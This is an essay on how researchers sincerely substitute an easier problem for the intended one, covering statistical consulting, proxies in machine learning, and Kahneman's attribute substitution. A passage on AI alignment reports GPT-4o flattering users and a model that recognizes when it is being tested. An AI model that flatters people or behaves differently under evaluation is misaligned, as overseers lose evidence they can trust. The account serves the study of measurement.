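# How researchers sincerely substitute an easier problem for the one they meant to solve

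## What it means to substitute an easier problem in good faith

Researchers sometimes set out to solve one problem, solve an easier one, and sincerely believe they have made progress on the first. Statisticians, psychologists, sociologists and AI researchers have all described this pattern, though they name and explain it differently. It isn't fraud, because nobody means to mislead. It also differs from an ordinary mistake, because the work on the easier problem may be correct.

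Suppose an employer wants software that will find "good" employees in a pile of applications. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, needs a specific outcome to predict, and "good" is too vague. The employer may really want personable people for the sales staff, but the company has only sales figures and no record of who is personable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe the next step, where a "good" employee becomes the person with the highest predicted sales.

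The employer set out to find good employees, which is its target problem. The software is used to solve an easier substitute problem, predicting sales. Sales figures serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for one nobody can measure directly. Turning "good" into something observable and measurable is called operationalization. Sincere substitution means working on a substitute problem while believing, without intent to mislead, that the result answers the target problem. The employer does this if it takes the software's ranking for a list of the best applicants.

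This employer is hypothetical. The example makes the structure of a switch easy to see, but it is not evidence of how often real employers make one, what they believe at the time, or what they lose by it.

### How well a measure stands for a concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that they could not observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Sales figures, for example, can be a fair measure of how well someone sells but a poor measure of how good a colleague they are.

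Suppose someone measures a person's height many times with a ruler. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average converges on h as the readings accumulate. No instrument measures socioeconomic status, s, directly, so a researcher might take income, i, and assume that s = i. Better income data can then make the estimate of i as precise as anyone likes, but it won't narrow the gap between i and s. An artist with a fortune and a small income will still come out too low. A substitution can survive careful work partly because all the care goes into measuring i.

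The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an indirect way to check the assumption when s can't be observed. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, restates their method. Researchers use theory to predict what a good measure should correlate with, what it should stay distinct from, and how stable it should be across settings, then test those predictions. No single test proves that the measure is right, but each one narrows the set of plausible measures. If sales figures are a good measure, for instance, they should rise and fall with managers' opinions of an employee, and they should not depend mainly on the employee's territory.

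### Where a switch can enter

A switch can enter when researchers choose the question, when they choose the measure, or when they interpret the result.

Financial aid shows how much can happen at the choice of question. A university could ask which students cannot afford to attend without help. Under "financial-aid leveraging", a practice that Passi and Barocas discuss, it asks instead how large a discount would lure each applicant away from a competitor. By one calculation they quote, a university that splits a $20,000 scholarship among four wealthier students gains an extra $240,000 over four years. The predictions behind such a scheme can be flawless, and no test of their accuracy will bring the poorer student back into view. (The universities presumably know what they are doing, so this is no case of sincerity.)

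Sales figures come in when the employer chooses a measure, but that choice is less separate from the choice of question than it looks. *The Measurement Revolution?* points out that a researcher who chooses among operationalizations may really be choosing among concepts. An employer who replaces sales figures with years of service has changed what "good" means. A series of small choices like this can take a project far from where it started, a process known as operationalization drift.

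Interpretation can go wrong even when the first two choices were sound. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a person as a reoffender if they are arrested again within two years. Its score may forecast arrests decently, but a reader who takes it as a forecast of crime is mistaken, because police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. Routine testing won't expose this error. As Passi and Barocas explain, the data for testing such a model usually carry the same labels as the data for training it, so the accuracy figure measures only how well the model predicts arrests. People may confuse arrest with crime so easily because of what psychologists call attribute substitution, which is judging a hard-to-assess property by an easier one that comes to mind first.

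### AI alignment and its measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Nearly every part of that definition is hard to measure. The intentions might be those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Testers have to infer a propensity from a small sample of behavior, so the system might do worse than anything they find. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch GPT-4o's excessive flattery of users. Some systems also recognize tests and behave differently in them. When the testing organization Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned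 being tested so often that Apollo decided its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Apollo noticed and reported the gap between good behavior in a test and good behavior in general, which a researcher who had sincerely substituted the easier problem would have missed.

Much of this research concerns language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. An easier problem can enter at all three points, when researchers choose a phenomenon,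 when they choose a task and metric to measure it, and when they interpret the score as support for a claim, such as that one model reasons better than another.

Researchers can easily substitute an easier problem without noticing. Exam writers who forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from their questions tests mathematics with convenient numbers. A high score on it doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

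Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets like "harmlessness", often had contested definitions. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so these figures need some caution. More importantly, a benchmark without validity evidence may still be good, and its authors may have thought hard about a definition that others contest. The review shows a lot of room for switching to an easier problem at each link, but it didn't set out to find what the benchmarks' authors believed.

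### Three things that look like sincere substitution

A researcher can narrow a problem and say so openly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's document does this with alignment. A common definition of alignment covers an AI system's goals, values and behavior, but scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice current research deals only with behavior. The document states this large reduction and explains it, so readers can decide how much a result about behavior tells them about goals. But somebody who later picks up the narrow definition without the explanation could sincerely believe that it was the whole problem.

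People can deliberately game a measure only if they know it differs from the goal. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to a prompt. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Because every score is partly luck, the highest of 27 tends to overstate the quality of the version that earned it, even if all 27 are equally good. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses. The number of versions can't by itself establish what Meta intended.

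Misrepresentation goes further and gives readers a false account of what happened. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* covers Yann LeCun's interview with the Financial Times on leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers would have assumed the scores all came from a single model. This is one departing executive's account, but it clearly describes misrepresentation.

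*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), distinguishes misconduct from sincere error in health research. HHS can find misconduct only if someone fabricated, falsified or plagiarized intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk. Honest error and differences of opinion don't count. HHS planned to define "honest error" but dropped the definition after commenters objected that it added no clarity. Even with a definition, the rule would rarely apply to a sincere substitution, because falsification concerns the accuracy of the research record. If an employer's data scientist reported every sales prediction correctly but described the result as a ranking of merit, the record could still be accurate.

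### What a case has to establish

Anyone who says that researchers sincerely substituted an easier problem is claiming that the researchers switched problems, that they didn't notice the switch, and that it mattered. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that researchers switched problems, we need a record, made before the work began, of the problem they meant to solve, and often none exists. After six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas concluded that people rarely start with fully formed goals, and that they work out what they want partly by trying to make it measurable. They don't fault the team for this, since they think every translation of a goal into something measurable is imperfect. If the employer never had a settled idea of a "good" employee, sales figures may have been its first definition, in which case there was no earlier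 problem to abandon.

Whether people noticed the substitution is harder to establish, because the finished work can look the same either way. One employer might choose sales figures in good faith. Another might choose a measure that predicts just as well because it happens to track race, and say nothing. Their software could be identical, so an investigator needs outside evidence to tell the two apart: what people wrote at the time, what they said in private, or how they reacted when somebody pointed out the substitution.

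Substituting an easier problem matters when it leads to a different conclusion or decision about the target problem than good work on that problem would have produced. Some proxies follow their targets closely enough that the substitution changes nothing, and an easier problem is sometimes a sensible first step toward the hard one.

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and many use predictive models to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Jacobs and Wallach write that many of these models replace that difficult task with a simpler one, predicting a patient's future costs from past costs. But costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed one such model and found that only 18% of the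 patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy.

The switch from needs to costs affected who received help, but it is unclear whether the designers noticed it. Jacobs and Wallach observe that researchers and practitioners in computing are often inclined to conflate a concept with its measure. That would be consistent with the designers not noticing, but it is a remark about the field, not a finding about the people who built these models. They may have believed that cost was need, or they may equally have known that it wasn't and judged it close enough.

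## Statisticians' reports of right answers to the wrong problem

Statistical consultants help other researchers design studies and analyze data. They have left a clearer record than the designers of the hospital models, because some have described mistakes from their own practice and how they were discovered.

Statistics students learn early that an error of the first kind is finding an effect that isn't there, and an error of the second kind is missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that he and many of his colleagues had helped researchers with standard tests "in good faith", thinking they had the right problem. They usually answered the question the researcher asked, but that question often had little bearing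 on what the researcher needed to know.

### An engineer's particle sizes

In Kimball's first example, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to know how particle sizes were distributed. He was willing to assume a normal distribution, so he needed only its mean and variance. His method couldn't detect particles smaller than 0.7 in diameter. He took a list of 19 sizes to a busy statistician in another group. The largest was 25.6, the next eight ranged from 7.1 down to 1.8, and the last ten ran from 1.6 down to 0.7 in steps of 0.1.

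The engineer asked how to estimate the mean and variance when the smallest particles were missing. Statisticians call a normal distribution truncated when everything below some point is cut off, and they have standard formulas for estimating the mean and variance of the whole distribution from the part that remains. The statistician gave the engineer a reprint on truncated normal distributions, and both men left satisfied.

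But the numbers on the list were fixed cut-offs, not measurements of a sample of particles. The engineer had used the sedimentation method, which starts with particles suspended in a liquid. Large particles sink faster than small ones, so the concentration at a given level falls over time. A physical law converts the time of each reading into a diameter, d, and the reading itself gives the percentage of particles larger than d. The diameters on the list therefore depended only on when the engineer took his readings. His observations were the percentages, which weren't on the list.

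Neither man noticed that the last ten numbers on the list are evenly spaced, which is unlikely for the sizes of ten randomly chosen particles. The engineer started on the formulas and soon got a statistic far outside the range of a table he needed. Kimball doesn't say which statistic, but the trouble is easy to reproduce. When a normal distribution is truncated from below, the variance of the remaining values is always smaller than the squared distance from their mean to the cut-off. For the engineer's numbers, the variance is about four times the squared distance. The engineer checked his arithmetic, found nothing wrong and reluctantly went back to the statistician, who realized "with great chagrin" what they had done.

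The right method was probit analysis, which fits a normal curve to percentages observed at fixed points. If the sizes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the proportion P of particles no larger than d satisfies

Φ⁻¹(P) = (d − μ)/σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Plotted against d, the converted percentages should lie close to a straight line that crosses zero at μ and has a slope of 1/σ. The missing small particles make the estimates less precise, but they need no special formula.

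This is good evidence of a switch, because Kimball reports both the question the engineer asked and the one he needed to ask. The engineer's good faith is hard to doubt, since he started calculating with the answer he got. The statistician's good faith is less clear, since he wanted to get rid of an uninteresting problem, and Kimball calls the reprint "an easy way out". The mistake seems to have caused the two men no more than some lost time and embarrassment, but only because they caught it.

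### A correction that left the gamma rays in

Kimball's second example concerns a geneticist who wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. Earlier experiments had found that mutations increase linearly with dose, so he planned to compare the slopes for the two kinds of radiation. His gamma source was essentially pure, but his neutron beam contained about 7 per cent gamma rays, so he "corrected" for them by reducing each neutron dose by 7 per cent. He then asked a newly qualified statistician to estimate the slopes and test the difference.

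The statistician fitted one line to each experiment:

y = a + bᵧx  
u = a + bₙv

Here y and u are the proportions of mutations in the gamma and neutron experiments, x is the gamma dose and v is the corrected neutron dose. The correction took the gamma rays out of the dose, but it couldn't take them out of the organisms. Any mutations they had caused were still in u. With w for the original, uncorrected dose, so that v = 0.93w, the right model was:

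y = a′ + b′ᵧx  
u = a′ + b′ᵧ(0.07w) + b′ₙ(0.93w)

The gamma slope now appears in both equations, so the two experiments need a joint analysis, and the test has to allow for correlated errors in the two slopes.

Replacing w with v/0.93 shows that the neutron slope in the first analysis was b′ₙ + 0.075b′ᵧ, the effect of the neutrons plus a small share of the effect of the gamma rays. That slope would overstate the neutrons' effect by about 7.5 per cent if the two kinds of radiation were equally potent, and by less than 1 per cent if neutrons were ten times as potent. Kimball reports only that the new estimates were "somewhat different". The switch certainly happened, but it may not have changed the geneticist's conclusion.

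Another mistake Kimball reports came to light by luck. A researcher phoned a statistician friend to ask how to compare two correlation coefficients, and the friend recommended a method that works only if the two are independent. When the researcher thanked him at a seminar some time later, the statistician learned "to his horror" that both coefficients came from the same observations and shared a variable.

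If they hadn't met, probably neither would have found out. Kimball recognized that errors of the third kind become known only when they are corrected, and he thought there must be many more. That's plausible, but we can't estimate how many from his cases. He was an insider who chose a few stories to argue for better training, and he gives no count of the consultations that went well.

### The probability of solving the wrong problem

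Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, redefined Kimball's error as a probability, the chance that someone who needed to solve one problem has solved a different one instead. They proposed to analyze it by comparing different representations of the same problem.

The probability of an error of the third kind, a right answer to the wrong problem, is much harder to estimate than that of an error of the first kind. A statistician can calculate how often a test will find an effect that isn't there, because the assumption of no effect implies what the data should look like. No comparable assumption describes how researchers choose problems. To estimate the probability from experience, someone would have to collect a large number of projects, establish the right problem for each and count how many researchers missed it. The second step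 is hard, because few researchers would miss the right problem if it were easy to establish. Adams and Hester (2013), in *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, write a formula for the chance of solving a problem correctly. They note that standard procedures supply the probabilities of the first two kinds of error, but that the probability of the third may be difficult to estimate.

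Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, describe a way around this. Suppose an administrator must decide whether to expand a community mental health program. On one view the services are cheap and effective, and on a rival view they are cheap but ineffective. The analyst spells out the assumptions behind each view, applies both to the same data, and asks how strongly the administrator believes each one. From the answers, the analyst can calculate the probability the administrator should assign to one view being false, given an initial belief in the other.

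That number measures the administrator's doubts, not how often administrators are wrong, so it will be reassuringly low for an administrator who is confident but mistaken. Mitroff and Bonoma also allow that both views might be false. They say that the inputs are subjective, so they aren't fooling themselves, but a reader who took the result for an error rate would be making an error of the third kind.

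### Hand's charge against the profession

Kimball worried mainly about beginners, but Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, accused many statisticians of pursuing questions that are mathematically tractable instead of the ones researchers need answered. He proposed deconstruction, which meant working out exactly what the researcher wants to know before choosing a technique.

In one of his examples, from a very common kind of study, a doctor wants to know whether the next patient will do better on treatment A or treatment B. If A₁ and B₁ are the scores that patient would get on each treatment, the question is whether P(A₁ > B₁) is greater than ½. But a patient who has had one treatment often can't have the other, so researchers compare two separate groups. The Wilcoxon test, a standard tool for this, checks whether P(A₁ > B₂) is greater than ½, where the two scores belong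 to different patients.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose three equally common types of patient would score 2, 4 and 0 on treatment A and 1, 3 and 5 on treatment B. Two of the three types do better on A, but a randomly chosen patient on A will outscore a randomly chosen patient on B only one time in three. The test will therefore favor B, and more data will only strengthen that result.

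Hand shows convincingly that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common. When Hand read the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, M. C. Fessey remarked that he did not know what "sampling fraction" justified the claim that much statistical analysis is misdirected. Hand's examples also give little evidence of what the researchers believed. Another discussant, Donald Preece, suggested that researchers' real questions are often how to get a significant result, how to get published and when they will be promoted. Someone who picks a convenient test for those reasons may know that it answers a different question.

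It isn't always clear which question is right. Hand discusses two teams who analyzed the same data on depression among women in London. Among women without an intimate relationship with a husband or boyfriend, 32 per cent of those who had experienced a severe life event became depressed, compared with 3 per cent of those who hadn't. Among women with such a relationship, the figures were 11 and 1 per cent. One team compared the differences (29 points against 10) and concluded that intimacy changed the effect of a severe event. The other compared the ratios, which were roughly ten or eleven to one in both groups, and concluded that it didn't.

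Hand thought neither team had defined precisely enough what it wanted to know. John Nelder, who opened the discussion, disagreed. He thought the first team's model was simply wrong, since models of that type can produce impossible negative values. Lakens (2017), in *Our statistics education turns a blind eye*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. Researchers can ask many questions of their data, often complementary ones, and Lakens calls telling them they want to know only one thing the "Statistician's Fallacy". On that view, some of Hand's wrong questions are good ones. A researcher goes wrong when they answer one question and believe they have answered another.

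### When there is no one to misunderstand

Kimball blamed inadequate communication. Researchers explain too little, perhaps because they doubt that a statistician will understand their field, and statisticians don't ask enough. Nelder told a story that supports this. A doctor once asked him how to fit a skewed distribution truncated at both ends, which is close to what the engineer wanted. Nelder asked why it was truncated, and the doctor said he had left out people he considered abnormal. Nelder told him to put them back and take logarithms, and the data then followed a normal distribution out to both ends.

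But in Kimball's two main examples, the mistake came before the conversation. The engineer had taken his cut-offs for a sample before he met the statistician, and the geneticist had devised his correction without help. The geneticist told the statistician about the correction, but the statistician failed to see what it implied. Kimball suspected that the young man had been eager to use his new skills on a problem that looked like one from graduate school, which sounds more like fixation on a familiar method than poor communication. A better conversation would probably have caught both mistakes, but poor communication didn't necessarily cause them.

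Hand offers a possible example in which poor communication can't be the cause, because the same researcher set the question and answered it. The statistician Bradley Efron was studying how a subatomic particle called the tau decays. He wanted to estimate one decay rate minus four others using a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values. Each experiment had measured only one of the five rates, so he trimmed each set of measurements separately and then subtracted. Hand points out that this generally gives a different answer from trimming the differences themselves, but he doesn't show that the answers differed in this case. Efron may also have known exactly what he was doing, since he explained in print why he couldn't use the differences.

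Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, wrote in *Decision Analysis* (2002) that he had "completely missed the boat" in his 1968 textbook. He had been so enamored of the mathematics that he neglected how to identify a problem, specify objectives and come up with alternatives. Strictly speaking, he was admitting that his book taught people how to solve problems but not how to find the right one. He may also have been too hard on himself, since Mitroff and Bonoma cite the same book in their discussion of problem definition.

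Raiffa had seen similar failings in others when he reviewed reports at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, in 1964. Analysts had often optimized the wrong thing because they had paid too little attention to competing objectives. In a 1978 talk, published in *Policy Analysis* as Raiffa (1982), he told young analysts to ask whether they were working on the problem that interested the client or the one that interested them.

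Raiffa came closest to describing a sincere substitution of his own in *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview with Fienberg (2008). He said that until the early 1960s he had framed every problem he thought of as starting with beliefs about some unknown quantity in a population, drawing a sample and updating the beliefs. He didn't know why it had taken him so long to change, and nobody had miscommunicated a problem to him. This is rare first-hand testimony that a researcher can fail to notice a restriction he has placed on his own problems. However, he was recalling it some forty years later, after building his later career on leaving the old approach behind, and he doesn't name a decision that went wrong because of the restriction.

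A student's thesis on oil drilling changed Raiffa's mind. An exploratory well is both a way to gather information and a final commitment, and drillers have to decide how to share the risk with partners. Raiffa couldn't comfortably fit these decisions into his usual form. He and his colleague Robert Schlaifer lost interest in the textbook of about 900 pages they had almost finished with John Pratt, and it didn't appear in finished form until 1995.

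## Experiments on answering an easier question than the one asked

Raiffa couldn't say why he had taken so long to notice the restriction on his own problems. Psychologists have found something similar on a much smaller scale, in experiments where people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The experimenter sets the question, so nobody has to reconstruct the target problem afterwards, which is a difficulty in most real cases.

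### How one attribute takes the place of another

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed attribute substitution as a general explanation in 2002. Kahneman's Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. She doesn't know this proportion, which is the target attribute, the thing she means to judge. But she can tell at once how easily she remembers couples who broke up quickly. This ease of recall is the heuristic attribute, which she uses in place of the target. If several couples come to mind, she gives a high percentage.

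The model requires a target attribute that is hard to bring to mind and a related one that is easy to bring to mind, or "accessible" in Kahneman's term. Some attributes, such as size, similarity, and whether something is good or bad, are nearly always accessible because people register them without trying. Others become accessible because of what has just happened. In one survey, college students reported how happy they were with life and how many dates they'd had in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the question about dates came first.

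Substitution also depends on people failing to correct it. In Kahneman's terms, System 1, which is fast and automatic, supplies an impression, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, is supposed to check it. The check is usually lax, even on simple arithmetic puzzles like the one about the price of a bat and a ball. The impression is relevant to the question and people feel confident in it, so nothing seems to need checking. Kahneman calls substitution a "silent process", since people who know which question they are trying to answer don't notice that they have answered a different one.

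People who notice that they have answered an easier question adjust their answer or abandon it. They do so when a relevant rule comes to mind early enough. Time pressure, a second task and even a good mood make a correction less likely, while intelligence and exposure to statistics make it more likely. Correction also depends on the subject, because people think statistically about games of chance much more readily than about someone's personality. When people do make a correction, it tends to be too small, because they start from their intuitive answer.

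### What Tom W. is studying

The best evidence for the model predates it by thirty years. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., who was intelligent but not truly creative, liked order, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. A psychologist had supposedly written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using projective tests, which infer personality from responses to ambiguous material. The students ranked nine graduate fields by how likely it was that Tom was now studying each.

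A separate group of 69 people ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. Another 65, who never saw the sketch, estimated the base rates, meaning the percentage of all first-year graduate students in each field.

| Field | Mean likelihood rank (1 = most likely) | Mean similarity rank (1 = most similar) | Mean estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.5 | 2.1 | 7% |
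| Engineering | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Business administration | 4.3 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Physical and life sciences | 4.3 | 4.5 | 12% |
| Library science | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3% |
| Law | 5.2 | 5.9 | 9% |
| Medicine | 5.8 | 5.9 | 8% |
| Humanities and education | 7.6 | 7.2 | 20% |
| Social science and social work | 8.0 | 8.2 | 17% |

Judged likelihood correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with the base rates, so the fields people thought likely for Tom tended to be the rarer ones. More than 95% of the students thought he was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, even though the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

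Good evidence about Tom could have justified that, but the students didn't think they had any. Their median estimate was that predictions from projective tests would pick the right field 23% of the time, compared with 53% for predictions from high school seniors' own accounts of their interests and plans. Since they trusted the evidence so little, they should have stayed close to the base rates.

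Kahneman and Tversky asked one group about similarity, the easy question, and a separate group about likelihood, the hard one. The two groups' answers matched almost exactly, and the information that should have made them differ had no visible effect. This design can therefore reveal a substitution that no participant reports, but only in the group averages. Some individual students may have reasoned quite differently.

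A follow-up study makes it doubtful that the students didn't know the base rates or took "likely" to mean something else. Another 105 people ranked the same fields for five ninth-grade boys, each with his own sketch. Some were told that such predictions were right about 55% of the time, and the rest that they were right about 27% of the time. The low figure made people less confident, but it brought their rankings no closer to the base rates. They then ranked the fields for "Don", knowing only that he was a graduate student. Those rankings had a correlation of .74 with the base rates, so people knew the base rates and used them when there was no sketch to distract them.

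The participants had no reason to mislead anyone, so they probably answered in good faith. Whether they noticed the switch can only be inferred from their answers, but a further result suggests that noticing might be hard. The researchers told the original students that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and asked for a theory that would explain it. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be wrong. Most found an explanation in the sketch itself, such as Tom's "deep moral sense".

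### Linda and the conjunction rule

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem leaves less room for disagreement about how much weight a personality sketch deserves. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Participants saw eight possible descriptions of her present life, including "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Some ranked these by how well they fitted Linda, and others by how probable they were.

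Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so whatever Linda is like,

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

Under the conjunction rule, a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Kahneman reports that 89% of the people who judged probability broke this rule by ranking the feminist bank teller higher. Of those who judged how well she fit each category, 85% gave the same order, which is reasonable for fit. The correlation between the two sets of average ranks was .99.

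These respondents were graduate students who knew some statistics, but they needed something to bring the rule to mind. Their training made a difference only when the researchers cut the list down to the two critical statements. The error rate then fell sharply among people with statistical training but stayed high among people without it.

### A survey of people who did know better

Tversky and Kahneman's first joint study, published in 1971, came closer to the situation of scientists planning research than the work with graduate students guessing at strangers' careers. In 1969 they surveyed 84 people at professional meetings of psychologists. Kahneman and Frederick (2012) recall in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first printed in 2002, that several respondents had written statistics textbooks.

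One question described an experiment on 20 subjects with a significant result, z = 2.23. If the researcher now ran 10 more subjects, what was the probability that this group would be significant by itself, on a one-tailed test? The median answer was .85. For an effect of a given size, z grows with the square root of the number of subjects, so if the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggests, the expected value for the new group is

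2.23/√2 ≈ 1.58

The threshold for significance is 1.645, so the new result should fall short slightly more often than not, and Tversky and Kahneman considered .48 a reasonable answer. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between .40 and .60. Kahneman and Frederick wrote that the mathematical psychologists in the survey "did know better" and that most could have worked out the answers on the back of an envelope.

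This is good evidence that experts can ignore what they know when they judge by intuition, but weaker evidence of attribute substitution. The respondents may have been judging whether the effect was real, or how closely a small sample resembles the population it comes from. Unlike in the Tom W. study, no separate group answered either of those easier questions, so nobody can compare the two sets of answers.

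The survey is also thinly documented. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, calls the article reporting it "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and knew of no replication. Syed was recommending a plan to repeat the questions, in simpler words, with members of the public. That study will test whether people in general make the error, but this report is about researchers, who were the original survey's respondents.

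Kahneman and Frederick note that researchers commonly choose samples too small to test their hypotheses fairly, which at least hints at real harm. Bad intuitions could be one cause, but so could the cost of paying subjects.

### Gigerenzer's objections

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer attacked this line of research in the 1990s. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) quote his criticisms and answer them with evident irritation.

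Gigerenzer objected that statisticians disagree about what probability means. Frequentists define it as how often something happens in the long run, so for them a single event, such as Linda's being a bank teller, has no probability, and a judgment about it can't be a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky replied that most people would accept that a man is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite an error. They also found that most participants would rather bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller than on her being a bank teller. Whatever probability means, that is a bad bet, because the first bet can never win when the second loses.

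A related objection, which matters more for sincere substitution, is that participants may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible" and so answered the question they thought they had been asked. The fault would then lie in communication, as Kimball believed it did in statistical consulting. Kahneman accepts that this may explain some results, but doubts that educated people think probability and similarity are the same thing. He also points to similar errors in tasks that never mention probability. In one, people offered an average of $33 for a set of 24 intact dishes, while others offered $23 for the same 24 dishes plus 16 more, 9 of them broken, although the larger set had 7 extra good dishes. They seem to have judged the average quality of the set instead of its total value.

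The errors become less common when people estimate frequencies, although Gigerenzer also argued that they disappear. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a health survey of 100 men, 65% of participants who estimated percentages broke the conjunction rule, compared with 25% of those who estimated numbers of men. They thought that counting helps because it makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. If so, counting should help only people who consider both groups together. They asked Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Of the students who answered both questions, 64% obeyed the rule. When different students answered each question, the median estimate was "13-20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.

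A much larger study by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, supports them on this point. It repeated an experiment that Kahneman had designed with his critic Ralph Hertwig. The 1,032 online participants were divided into groups, which estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted different descriptions. The average estimate was about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig had suggested that people might read "and" as adding the two groups together, but the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" gave almost the same average, about 20.

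The same participants also read about James, a rebellious craftsman from a bohemian family. They estimated that about 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists, so the error didn't appear. In 2002 Kahneman had said there were no documented exceptions when separate groups made the judgments, but the result for James is one.

James lends some support to Gigerenzer's complaint that heuristics are vague enough to explain almost anything after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky answered that they didn't need to define similarity in advance, because they could measure it by asking people to rank it. That works for Tom W., where a separate group answered the easier question. In a postscript they added that much good psychology doesn't specify exactly when its principles apply. That's fair, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to explain a real research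 project this way, because a critic who already knows what the researchers concluded can nearly always think of an easier question that their conclusion would answer.

### From a quick judgment to years of research

Researchers have time, written notes, colleagues and repeated chances to reconsider. By Kahneman's account, some of this should help. But time helps only people who see a reason to reconsider, and people don't notice when they substitute an easier question. A researcher's easier problem may also yield correct and publishable results, which give little reason to doubt it.

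Seeing the two statements side by side helped most in the experiments. Researchers can do the same by writing down the target problem and rereading it when they have a result. Those who see only the current version of the problem are like the Stanford students who answered just one question about Linda.

Colleagues and reviewers can help if they think of something different, but they may not if they share the author's training. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies by Loren and Jean Chapman in which people looked at patients' drawings alongside their diagnoses. Clinical psychologists and laypeople alike saw links that weren't in the data, such as one between paranoia and drawings with peculiar eyes, and kept believing in them despite contradictory cases. A clinician reviewing another clinician's work might well have approved it. Kimball's engineer was luckier, because his calculation gave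 a number too strange to ignore.

The experiments also can't explain why a substitution lasts. The Tom W. experiment could help explain why a scientist chooses an easier problem in a moment of inattention, but the scientist might then stay with it for ten years because of grants, students and a growing list of papers. Or the substitution might last because of surrogation, in which people come to treat a measure of a goal as the goal itself.

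Feedback can improve some of these judgments. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, trained 100 people with backgrounds in science or social science on a task that showed them samples of different sizes. The participants got better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples before answering. But a scientist choosing a research problem may wait years for feedback on whether it was the right one.

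## Experiments on whether people notice the switch

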